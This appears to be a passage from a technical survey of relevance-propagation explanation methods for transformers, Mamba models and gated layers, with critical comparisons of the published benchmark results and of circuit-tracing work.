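AttnLRP sends relevance to the words that direct attention, but attention also depends on the positions of those words. If every token can attend to every other, an attention head by itself cannot use word order, because it adds up values and order does not change a sum. Each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Transformers therefore need position information, which they get in one of two main ways.

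### How a transformer represents order

The original transformer adds a position vector P_i to each word embedding E_i, so the first layer receives z_i = E_i + P_i. It calculates the position vectors from sines and cosines of different frequencies. Other models learn a table with one vector per position.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) leaves the embeddings alone and rotates the queries and keys in every layer, by an angle that grows with the token's position. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), it has become the predominant method in large language models, including the LLaMA and DeepSeek families. The head groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. With the standard settings in *LeRoPE* (2026), the first pair turns by one radian per token and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. The score between a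 query at position j and a key at position i becomes

```
s_ij = q_j · (R_(i−j) k_i) / √d
```

where R_(i−j) is a rotation that depends only on the distance and direction between the two tokens. Moving both tokens ten places along leaves the score unchanged.

A simpler method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the tokens.

Position alone can make attention uneven. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that, even when all the tokens are identical, a RoPE head does not in general spread its attention evenly.

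### Position as a second input

In *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues argue that existing LRP methods for transformers overlook the relevance of a token's position. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair of token and position. It adds new rules for the position and uses AttnLRP's rules for everything else.

For added position vectors, the epsilon rule is enough:

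```
R(P_i) = P_i / (E_i + P_i + ε) · R(z_i)
```

The rule applies to each coordinate. If the word contributes 3 and the position contributes 1, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the word gets 1.5 of that relevance and the position gets 0.5. The same rule applies to sine and cosine encodings, because a program can store them as a table of fixed numbers.

A method that keeps only the word's share loses the 0.5, which breaks conservation. Bakish and colleagues measured this loss on DeiT, a family of vision transformers. Positional relevance made up 16.8% of the total in the tiny model, 22.4% in the small one and 9.2% in the base model.

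Whether these shares are lost depends on where the backward pass stops. In their conservation check, Ali and colleagues took the sum of word and position vectors as the input. Each token then receives R(z_i), which contains both shares, so the total is conserved. PA-LRP also adds the two shares in its final score for a token, so that score equals R(z_i) apart from the treatment of negative values. The loss occurs only if the program continues to the word embeddings alone or to the pixels. The conservation argument is therefore about what counts as an input and does not show an error in the older rules.

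### Splitting relevance with a rotation

The older rules also conserve relevance with RoPE. They treat the rotation as a fixed linear map and pass the relevance of a rotated query to the original query. Bakish and colleagues assume that the standard rules conserve relevance when they prove that their own rule does. Their objection here is that the older rules assign no relevance to position.

PA-LRP treats the rotation as a factor in a product and applies the equal split. Half the relevance of each rotated query and key goes to the rotation, and half goes to the unrotated vector:

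```
R(rotation of token i) = ½ · R(rotated query of i) + ½ · R(rotated key of i)
```

In the small attention head used to illustrate AttnLRP, the query and the key each received about 0.05 of an output of 0.9, or about 0.1 together. If that head used RoPE, the two rotations would together receive about half of that 0.1, and the rest would go to the query and key.

CP-LRP normally cannot assign relevance to rotations, because they affect only the attention weights, which it holds constant. Some newer architectures, however, also put position information into the values. *RoVE* (2026) describes how this happens in DeepSeek-V4, where keys and values share one compressed representation. Position information therefore enters the values, and the model has to apply an inverse rotation to the head's output. In such a model, a rotation lies on the value path, so a method that holds attention weights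 constant could assign relevance to it.

The equal split ignores how the rotation changes the score. Take one pair of coordinates, with a query and key of length 1, so that the score before dividing by √d is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the distance between the tokens turns the key by 60 degrees relative to the query. If the two vectors pointed the same way before, the rotation lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. If the key started 60 degrees behind the query, the same rotation raises the score from 0.5 to 1. The equal split gives the rotations half of the score's relevance in both cases, and would do so even if they didn't change the score.

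*LLM Biases* (2026) shows that distance and content are entangled in a RoPE score, so it is hard to see how any rule could separate them cleanly. The paper uses a simplified approximation of the score to study the effect of position alone.

The objection that You and colleagues raise against repeated halving also applies here. PA-LRP rotates the query and the key separately, so the two rotations together get half of the score's relevance. Applying the single relative rotation R_(i−j) to the key instead would produce the same score, but the rotation would get a quarter of the relevance, and the query's share would rise from a quarter to a half.

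### Splitting relevance with a distance penalty

For ALiBi, PA-LRP uses the epsilon rule to split a score's relevance between the content part and the penalty. It then splits the penalty's share between the two position numbers by treating the distance as the sum of one position and the negative of the other.

An example shows the trouble with this second step. A head at position 2 attends to positions 1 and 2. All content scores are zero, and the penalty is 2.2 per position of distance, so the attention weights are 0.9 for position 2 and 0.1 for position 1. If the token at position 2 has a value of 1 and the token at position 1 has a value of 0, the output is 0.9. Swapping the two values would lower it to 0.1, so the output depends heavily on token order.

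AttnLRP's rules for the earlier steps assign the penalty a relevance of about 0.1. The epsilon rule then gives 0.2 to position 2 and −0.1 to position 1. If the same two tokens stood at positions 1,002 and 1,001, the head would compute the same output, but the shares would be about 99 and −99. The shares therefore depend on where the numbering starts, which ALiBi was designed to ignore. The paper's formula also omits the minus sign for the second position, so its shares do not add up to the penalty's relevance. Bakish and colleagues did not test a model with ALiBi.

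### Adding up the layers

A RoPE model applies rotations in every layer, so PA-LRP collects positional relevance separately for each layer. The final score of a token adds these amounts to the relevance of its embedding, and counts only positive values:

```
R_i = Σ_c max(0, R(E_ic)) + Σ_layers Σ_c max(0, R(P_ic))
```

Here c runs over the coordinates of the embedding or the position encoding. Bakish and colleagues drop the negative values so that negative contributions in the last layers cannot cancel positional relevance from other layers. But this breaks the conservation they began by defending. For example, relevances of 3 and −2 sum to 1, but the formula counts them as 3. Dropping negative values also means that the final map cannot show a token counting against the output.

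### A task that depends only on position

Bakish and colleagues construct a two-token example of an attention head with ALiBi to show that the older rules can miss position entirely. The query, key and value weights are all zero, and every value is the constant b. The only nonzero score is the 1 that ALiBi contributes for the distance between the tokens, so the output for the second token is 1 × b + 0 × b = b. The older rules give both tokens zero relevance, because the value path ends in a constant and the query-key path ends in zero weights. PA-LRP assigns relevance to the position term.

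This calculation leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73b + 0.27b = b, whatever the distance between the tokens. Position then has no effect on the output, so its relevance should be zero, and PA-LRP would also give zero. The same is true of a RoPE head that attends to identical tokens, because its uneven attention weights average identical values.

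In a single attention head of this kind, position matters only because it determines which of several different values the head copies, as in the earlier example with values of 1 and 0. In that example, the older rules correctly give relevance to the token that the head copied, but they do not show that the head copied it because it was nearer. This omission is real but smaller than the lemma suggests.

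### Results on text

Bakish and colleagues ran their text experiments on LLaMA models, which use RoPE. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2-7B and Tiny-LLaMA to classify film reviews, and used LLaMA 3-8B without fine-tuning to answer multiple-choice questions and predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. The activation test restores words in order of relevance. The table shows the test's area under the curve (higher is better) and the squared error in the model's output (lower is better). "Position only" ranks words by positional relevance alone.

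| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | Area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | Error | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | Area | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| | Error | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | Area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | Error | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | Area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
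| | Error | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

PA-LRP beats AttnLRP in every row, but some of the margins are tiny, and the paper gives no error ranges. The paper reports that PA-LRP lowered the error on Tiny-LLaMA by 51%, but that figure is for the position-only scores; PA-LRP lowered it by 39%. In the pruning test, which removes the least relevant words first, PA-LRP was also ahead on every measure except the error on Tiny-LLaMA, which was 4.08 against 4.03 for AttnLRP.

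Much of the gain seems to come from how PA-LRP adds up relevance. Without the separate collection in each layer, its area on LLaMA 2-7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, and the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures from the two tests. Bakish and colleagues describe the separate collection and the removal of negative values as parts of one mechanism, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of them helps. They also do not say whether they removed negative values from the AttnLRP scores.

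Surprisingly, positional relevance alone ranks words about as well as AttnLRP. Bakish and colleagues conclude that it carries a significant part of the signal. But with RoPE, the equal split gives the rotations exactly as much relevance as the unrotated queries and keys, before negative values are dropped. The position-only score therefore mostly measures how relevant a word's queries and keys were in each layer, which depends heavily on the word itself. I think this more likely explains why the score ranks words so well.

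The tests cannot directly test positional relevance, because each placeholder occupies the same position as the word it replaces. They measure the effect of losing a word's content. Bakish and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would keep the words, change their positions, and check whether the output changed most for the words with the highest positional scores.

### Results on images

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on the three DeiT models, using ImageNet photographs. They removed pixels in both orders and measured the area under the accuracy curve for the model's predicted class. They also measured how well the maps overlapped with hand-labelled object outlines. Each cell gives the AttnLRP result first and the PA-LRP result second.

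| Model | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 43.8, 50.1 | 2.8, 3.6 | 52.9, 55.9 |
| Small | 50.7, 53.5 | 10.5, 9.1 | 50.0, 51.7 |
| Base | 52.2, 55.0 | 10.8, 9.9 | 50.1, 51.4 |

PA-LRP was better at identifying pixels the model didn't need, but less reliable at finding the most important ones. At finding the important pixels, it did worse on the tiny model, and also on the base model (9.2 against 8.0) when the curve was measured for the labelled class instead of the predicted one.

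In the heatmaps, AttnLRP concentrates relevance on a few patches, such as a bird's beak, while positional relevance spreads over the whole animal, which may explain these results. Wide coverage keeps the object in the image longer when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and it improves the overlap with the outline. But a heatmap that covers the whole bird scores higher on the outline test even if the model relied only on the beak. Bakish and colleagues suggest that positional relevance captures structure and typical surroundings, such as boats on water, but they did not test this.

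A simple control for DeiT, which adds its position vectors at the input, would be to read AttnLRP's relevance at the sum of patch and position vectors. That relevance would include the positional share without any new rule. If the resulting maps did as well as PA-LRP's, the improvement would not depend on treating position as a separate input.

Neither a reply to the paper nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. AttnLRP's original rules remain in use, for example in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses token relevance to reduce false statements by models that process images and text.

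## State-space models and gated feed-forward layers

Newer sequence models multiply signals as often as LSTMs and transformers do, and it is often harder to tell which factor is the gate. The best-known example is Mamba, a selective state-space model. Like an LSTM, it carries a state from token to token, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the running time of attention grows with the square of the length. In a simplified form, a Mamba block computes

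```
h_t   = A_t · h_(t−1) + B_t · x_t      state
y_t   = C_t · h_t                      reading from the state
out_t = y_t · SiLU(W u_t)              gate
```

Here u_t is the block's input at token t, and x_t is the same input after a linear layer, a short convolution and an activation function. "Selective" means that the network computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the current token, so the token affects how much of the old state the network keeps, how much new content it adds and what it reads out. SiLU is z·σ(z), which is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones.

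### What MambaLRP holds constant

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) used much the same approach as Ali and colleagues had for transformers. They applied Gradient×Input to each layer, found three places where total relevance was not conserved, and repaired those layers by detaching terms.

The SiLU multiplies its input z by σ(z), which also depends on z, so Gradient×Input counts the input's influence twice. At z = −2 the output is −0.24. If the relevance at the output is also −0.24, Gradient×Input assigns the input +0.18, which has the wrong sign. MambaLRP treats σ(z) as a constant, which gives the identity rule, so the input receives the output's relevance unchanged.

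In the recurrence, total relevance changes because A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input. MambaLRP holds all three constant, and the epsilon rule then divides relevance between the old state and the current token in proportion to their contributions. For example, if the old state contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the current token contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, a relevance of 10 splits into 9 and 1. The current token may be the reason the network kept 90% of the old state, but, as with the signal-take-all rule, it receives no relevance for that.

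Gradient×Input doubles the relevance at the final gate, as it does at any product of two signals. MambaLRP splits the relevance equally between the two signals there, although earlier rules for LSTMs gave the gates none. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that halving the gradient preserves its direction, whereas detaching one factor would change it. They tested detaching the gate, and it performed worse.

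Two differences from an LSTM probably explain why the equal split works here. An LSTM gate stays between 0 and 1, but a SiLU has no upper limit. It passes large positive inputs on almost unchanged, so the block then multiplies two signals instead of scaling one by a fraction. The gate is also outside the recurrence, so the equal split halves relevance once per block, not at every time step as in an LSTM.

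### Deletion tests on Mamba

The table gives the area between the two deletion curves, so higher values are better. The language model has 130 million parameters and classifies film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. Vim-S, an image network built from Mamba blocks, classifies ImageNet photographs. MambaAttr combines gradients with attention-like weights computed from the recurrence.

| Method | Film reviews | Photographs |
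|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.078 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.857 | 1.217 |
| MambaAttr | 1.190 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP, ordinary gradients in the recurrence | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| MambaLRP, gate held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| MambaLRP, ordinary gradients at the gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| MambaLRP, ordinary gradients at the SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |

Holding the recurrence's coefficients constant matters most by far. More surprisingly, ordinary gradients through the gate, which double the relevance, did better than holding the gate constant, which conserves it. Conservation alone therefore cannot explain why the equal split worked best. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not try an equal split inside the recurrence.

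They also used the method to check how a larger Mamba model found a passkey hidden in a long text. In one case the model produced the right digits, but MambaLRP assigned the relevance to a distracting sentence about "room 6300", which contained the same number. Checking only the answer would have missed this. Deleting the passkey sentence and the distracting sentence in turn would directly test whether the explanation was right.

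In most of the passkey examples, the token just before the generated one received the most relevance. The equal split may contribute to this, because Mamba computes the gate from the current token alone. The gate's half of the relevance therefore stays at the current position, and only the other half can reach earlier tokens through the recurrence.

A copying task points the same way. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, trained models to repeat a sequence, so the correct source of each output token was known. Their method unrolls the recurrence. Token j reaches the output at token i with the weight

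```
C_i · (A_i · … · A_(j+1)) · B_j
```

which plays the role of an attention weight. LaTIM multiplies this contribution by the gate but gives the gate itself no credit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its variants identified the sources with scores of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.40 for MambaLRP. On a stricter measure, which counts how many of the top-ranked tokens are correct, the gap was smaller, at 0.27 to 0.36 against 0.20.

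Copying depends on where content comes from, so it favours methods that track only content. LaTIM is also only approximate for the original Mamba, because the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the SiLU, whose output cannot be divided exactly among those tokens. Pitorro and Treviso removed this error by retraining a version of Mamba without the activation. For the later Mamba-2, which MambaLRP does not cover, they treat the added normalisation layer as a fixed linear map, much as CP-LRP does.

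### Giving the selection its share

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes propagation through Mamba's recurrence as unproblematic once its coefficients are fixed. The arithmetic is unproblematic, but fixing the coefficients removes the selection that distinguishes Mamba from older state-space models.

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, assign relevance to the coefficients as well. They work with VMamba, an image network that scans each picture in four directions, and explain the difference between its score for the picture and its score for a reference image. If a and b change from a₀ and b₀ to their actual values, with changes Δa and Δb, the product rule is

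```
R_a = b₀ · Δa + ½ · Δa · Δb
R_b = a₀ · Δb + ½ · Δa · Δb
```

Like the Shapley shares for a gate and a signal, this splits the relevance equally between the two when both reference values are zero, and gives it all to the signal when the gate does not change from its reference value. MambaLIFT gets the reference values by running the network on the reference image.

The maps depend heavily on the choice of reference image. Maps computed with a black reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with maps computed with a uniform mean-colour reference, although both sets of scores added up correctly. The method therefore averages the maps computed with four random-noise references.

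New content enters VMamba's state through a product of three factors, so the order of multiplication could affect each factor's share of the relevance. MambaLIFT avoids this by treating the three factors together. Kakati and Puhan also measured the effect of splitting the product two factors at a time. The resulting maps had rank correlations of at least 0.994 with those from the direct rule, so the order hardly mattered here, although the problem is serious in principle.

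In the deletion test on 1,000 photographs, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller VMamba model, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger one. When the test replaced pixels with a blurred copy instead of the mean colour, MambaLIFT's lead shrank to a few hundredths on the smaller model, and the two methods were statistically equivalent on the larger one.

Even MambaLIFT's lead with mean-colour pixels may not come from the selection. On the images that Kakati and Puhan used for tuning, MambaLIFT with a single mean-colour reference reached at most 3.83, slightly below MambaLRP's best of 3.85. Only the version with four noise references scored higher, at 4.10. Both methods also depended heavily on the gamma rule in the convolutions, which raised MambaLRP's score from 1.89 to 3.85. In Vim-S, the same rule raised it only from 4.68 to 4.72. MambaLIFT takes 3.2 to 8.7 seconds per image on the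 smaller model, compared with 0.06 for MambaLRP.

Kakati and Puhan then tested the selection's relevance by resetting the selection coefficients in one block to their reference values and comparing the change in the score with the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned to them. The rank correlation was −0.09, compared with 0.29 for the content that enters the state. MambaLIFT accounts for the whole score by sending relevance to the selection, but the amount it assigns does not predict how the score changes when the selection is reset.

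In their software checks, they planted four errors in the code. One of them, a wrong SiLU derivative, left conservation intact, but a comparison with ordinary gradients for very small changes found it. Checking conservation alone can therefore miss errors in implementations of such rules.

### xLSTM and linear attention

xLSTM, a revised LSTM, would need a rule for a different kind of gate. According to *Distil-xLSTM* (2025), it replaces the sigmoid with an exponential, adds a normaliser to keep the values in range, and in one variant stores its memory as a matrix. In the variant with ordinary memory cells, the memory adds up past contents weighted by their gates, the normaliser adds up the gates alone, and the cell divides one by the other. If the forget gates equal 1, the weights on past contents are exactly a softmax of the input gates' totals. A rule for xLSTM would therefore face the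 questions that softmax raises in attention as well as those about LSTM gates. No such rule seems to have appeared by December 2026.

More work has been done on linear-attention layers. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives propagation rules for ordinary attention and for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that partly erases the value stored under a key before writing a new one. The key therefore affects both the erasing and the writing, and a rule that treats keys as constants would assign it no relevance for either.

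### Gated feed-forward layers and expert routers

Transformers also contain products outside attention. In many current language models, including the LLaMA family, a feed-forward layer computes

```
SiLU(W_1 x) · (W_2 x)
```

and passes the result through another linear layer. Both factors come from the same token's vector. If W_1 x is 3 and W_2 x is 2, the SiLU gives 2.86 and the product is 5.72. Nothing about 2.86 and 2 marks one as the control and the other as the content. This product has nearly the same form as Mamba's gate, and AttnLRP gives it the same equal split.

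Mixtral adds a router to gated feed-forward layers. For each token, the router scores eight feed-forward networks, called experts, and selects the two with the highest scores. A softmax turns those two scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the two experts' outputs. The version of CP-LRP that Ali and colleagues published did not cover gated feed-forward layers or routers. Achtibat and colleagues extended it for their comparison using the same approach, treating the SiLU factor and the router's weights as constants.

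That extension accounts for much of CP-LRP's poor result on Mixtral. AttnLRP beat it by 46 percentage points in the question-answering test, with 18 coming from the router rule and 8 from the rule for the gated product. The overlap between the relevant tokens and the answer also rose from 0.40 to 0.72, and the router rule contributed 0.15 of that gain, slightly more than attention did. However, Achtibat and colleagues replaced the rules in only one order, so a different order might divide the gap differently.

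Why the router rule helps so much is less clear. Suppose the router gives two experts scores of 2 and 1, which become weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and their outputs in some coordinate are 4 and 0. The combined output is 2.92. With a relevance of 2.92, AttnLRP divides it as follows:

| Destination | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First expert's output | 2.92 | 1.46 |
| Router scores, in total | 0 | 0.39 |
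| Lost in the softmax | 0 | 1.07 |

Most of the relevance assigned to the router disappears. The rule may therefore help partly because it halves the relevance flowing through the experts, which leaves a larger share for the skip connection around them, and not because it identifies what determined the router's selection. Testing a version that halves the experts' relevance but sends none to the router would distinguish between these explanations.

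Neither method explains the router's choice of experts. The six experts that the router rejected do not enter the softmax, so their scores receive no relevance. If a third expert narrowly missed selection, a tiny change in the token's vector could make it replace one of the chosen two and change the output abruptly, but neither method would show this.

### Automating the rules

Each of these architectures needed its own analysis and usually its own code. Lee and Millan Arias wrote DynamicLRP to try to remove this need. The software applies relevance propagation rules to the graph of basic operations that a deep-learning library records to compute gradients.

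The difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients need. The derivative of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the library does not keep a and b, but an LRP rule needs them to divide the relevance in proportion. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder called a promise and proceeds in four steps:

1. It moves on down the graph from the addition without yet dividing the relevance, and notes each operation it passes.
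2. It stops at the first operation whose stored values allow it to recover that operation's output.
3. It repeats the noted operations in their original order to rebuild the missing term.
4. Once it has all the terms, it divides the relevance and carries each share down through the noted operations.

Skip connections can block this procedure because one branch of an addition may need a value that lies beyond a second branch, while the second branch needs relevance from the first. DynamicLRP then searches ahead of the normal order until it finds the value. Its running time remains proportional to that of an ordinary backward pass. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP produced 9.7 explanations per second, compared with 6.0 for the existing AttnLRP software, but it used 1.6 gigabytes of memory instead of about 1.

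Of the 25 operations that its rules did not cover, 24 were a variant of the split operation in Mamba. The version tested has 24 blocks, so each block probably contained one. A rule for this variant is easy to add, but 99.92% coverage can still leave a gap in every layer of one model. Coverage also means only that a rule exists for an operation, and Lee and Millan Arias did not run a deletion test on Mamba.

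Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on question answering. The most relevant token fell inside the labelled answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. Against the answer the model actually gave, which is the better standard for an explanation, the figures were 97.5% and 98.6%. On the image network VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 in a deletion test, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library. Its tie with AttnLRP on the vision transformer is weaker evidence, because Lee and Millan Arias had set its rules to imitate AttnLRP and skip the softmax.

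DynamicLRP thus automates the application of rules but leaves the choice of rules to the user, and even addition requires a choice. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute value, so terms of 6 and −1 get 6/7 and 1/7 of it. A term with the opposite sign to the sum then appears to support it, whereas the epsilon rule would give that term a negative share.

Applying relevance rules to basic operations makes it harder to choose a rule for products. In the graph, an LSTM's forget gate, Mamba's output gate and the step that keeps part of Mamba's old state are all multiplications. The test results favour giving the forget gate no relevance and Mamba's output gate half. A single rule for multiplication cannot do both, so someone still has to tell the software which factor is a gate.

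## Tracing components inside language models

Relevance passes through every neuron and attention head on its way back to the input words, so one backward pass scores a model's internal components as well as its input. Voita and colleagues used these scores in 2019 to rank the attention heads of translation models. Researchers now use them to look for circuits, small groups of components that together produce a behaviour such as making a verb agree with its subject. Components are also easier to test than words, because a researcher can replace a single internal value with the one the model computes on another normal sentence, while deleting a word leaves a broken sentence.

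### Swapping activations and estimating the result

This exchange is called activation patching. For example, a model should continue "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the two names, so the right answer is "John".

1. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores every component's activation.
2. The model then processes the first prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by its value from the second prompt.
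3. The effect of the component is the change in the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

The result is exact for that swap, but each component needs its own run. Attribution patching is a cheap approximation that covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass:

```
estimated effect = (a_patch − a_original) · ∂L/∂a
```

Here a is the component's activation and L is the gap between the two scores. If the patched value is zero, this is Gradient×Input with the sign reversed. Relevance patching (*RelP*) replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient, which is the component's relevance divided by its activation.

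The earlier example of layer normalisation shows why this can help. Normalising (3, 0, −3) gives a first coordinate of 1.22. If a patch changes the 3 to −3, that output falls by 1.93. The gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.41, because a small decrease in the 3 also shrinks the divisor, which offsets most of the fall. Once the coordinate drops below the mean, however, a smaller divisor makes the fall larger. Holding the divisor constant gives an estimate of 1.63. For the smaller change from 3 to 0, used in the CP-LRP example, the two estimates are about equally wrong.

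*RelP* compares both estimates with true patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, using eight models. The table shows correlations for four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell. The running total is the vector that every block adds its output to.

| Model | Running total | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
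| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP came closer to true patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. But it reached only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2 7B, the largest model, and all the prompts came from three sentence templates.

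The paper lists constant attention weights among the rules for transformers but does not apply that rule in these tests, so the softmax keeps its ordinary gradient. The GPT-2 models also have no gated layers, so their improvement comes entirely from the constant divisor and the identity rule. The results are strong for those two rules together, but they are not evidence for holding attention weights constant.

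### Sending the signal to queries and keys

Layer-wise Target Propagation, the method of Jantsch and colleagues, propagates through the attention weights and needs no second prompt. It starts with the vector that the model's last layer uses to compute the chosen word's score and carries this vector backward through the network. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that arrives there. In each head, half of the signal follows the value path, and the query and key paths get a quarter each, as in AttnLRP.

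On the task with the two names, Jantsch and colleagues compared these scores with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise.

The method did less well in a test that restores components in order of their scores and measures the probability of the right answer. On factual prompts it beat attribution patching, with a total of 123.5 against 81.4. (Totals can exceed 100 because the model does better without components that lower the probability of the right answer.) On the task with the names, it scored 86.9, below the 92.9 achieved by simply ranking heads by the size of their activations.

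Jantsch and colleagues also varied the shares. On the factual prompts, word scores were best when 50% to 70% of the signal went to the content paths (the values and the ungated factor in feed-forward layers) and the rest to queries, keys and gates. Component scores were best when the content paths received about 20%. An equal split was a compromise between the two. This result counts against methods that ignore the query-key path when looking for components, although the best shares may differ on other tasks.

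### Choosing neurons by relevance

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies RelP to single feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, this time holding attention weights constant and splitting relevance equally at the gated layers. In a test of subject-verb agreement, keeping about 200 neurons selected with RelP and setting all the others to their average values preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Setting those 200 to their average values instead removed almost all of it. Integrated Gradients needed more neurons, and ten backward passes instead of one.

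Part of this success comes from the definition of a neuron. Earlier work treated the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the values just before the layer's last linear step, which made circuits about 100 times smaller even with Integrated Gradients.

The researchers also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP identified 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

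Other interventions show that changing a neuron with high relevance does not always have the expected effect. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for neurons in attention heads that would make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without any examples in the prompt. They ranked neurons with an LRP-modified gradient, then repeatedly adjusted which neurons they changed and by how much. Between 1 and 64 neurons usually sufficed. But before the adjustment, some of the 16 top-ranked neurons for French lowered the right answer's score, and the best strength for one neuron depended on the strength of another. The final result therefore depends heavily on the adjustment and does not show that the original ranking was right.

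In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP to find neurons that LLaMA 2-7B needs for a particular language. They switched off neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few texts of that language. The table gives the accuracy on four-choice tests, where guessing yields about 25%.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Chosen for Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
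| Chosen for Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

The Vietnamese neurons clearly matter for Vietnamese, but switching them off also lowered the English score by 10.6 points, almost as much as switching off the neurons chosen for English, which lowered it by 11.0. Switching off the Chinese neurons hurt performance in Chinese less than switching off random neurons did. Le and Li describe the specialisation as selective but not exclusive, which fits the Vietnamese result better than the Chinese one.

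### How much a working intervention proves

An intervention can confirm that a set of neurons matters without confirming that the rule used to select it is sound. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares RelP with a patching method based on Integrated Gradients on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for heads and feed-forward blocks had a rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 for these components and 0.16 for single neurons, where 1 means identical circuits.

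Yet with both methods, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy more than removing another task's neurons, by 27 points with RelP and 29 with the other method. Two largely different sets of neurons can therefore both be important, probably because the model uses far more neurons than either set contains. For whole heads and blocks, the difference was only 5 points with RelP and 1 with the other method, since circuits for unrelated tasks shared many of the same blocks.

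RelP's advantage over plain gradients also depends on the test. On a benchmark for finding circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 on Llama 3.1 for both RelP and attribution patching, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

The direct comparison with patching is better evidence because it checks each estimate against a measured effect, but it cannot validate conservation. For the product 0.5 × 4 = 2, setting either factor to zero lowers the output by 2. Gradients predict this correctly, while the equal split assigns each factor only 1. If patching further down sets both factors to zero, the output still falls by 2, but now the equal split is correct (1 + 1) and the gradients predict 4 (2 + 2). The rule that agrees with patching therefore depends on where the researcher intervenes. Correlation is also unaffected by the overall scale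 of the estimates, so it would not reveal that all of them were twice as large as the true effects.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. The substitute is made up of features, which are artificial neurons that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers add a correction for the substitute's errors and hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. This is the same simplification that CP-LRP makes, although they do not present their method as LRP.

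With these terms fixed, the total entering each feature is a weighted sum, apart from biases:

```
input to feature t = Σ_s a_s · w_(s→t)
```

The strength of the connection from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is the activation a_s multiplied by the weight w_(s→t). The epsilon rule uses the same terms to divide relevance. These connections form an attribution graph, which shows how features lead from the prompt to the next word.

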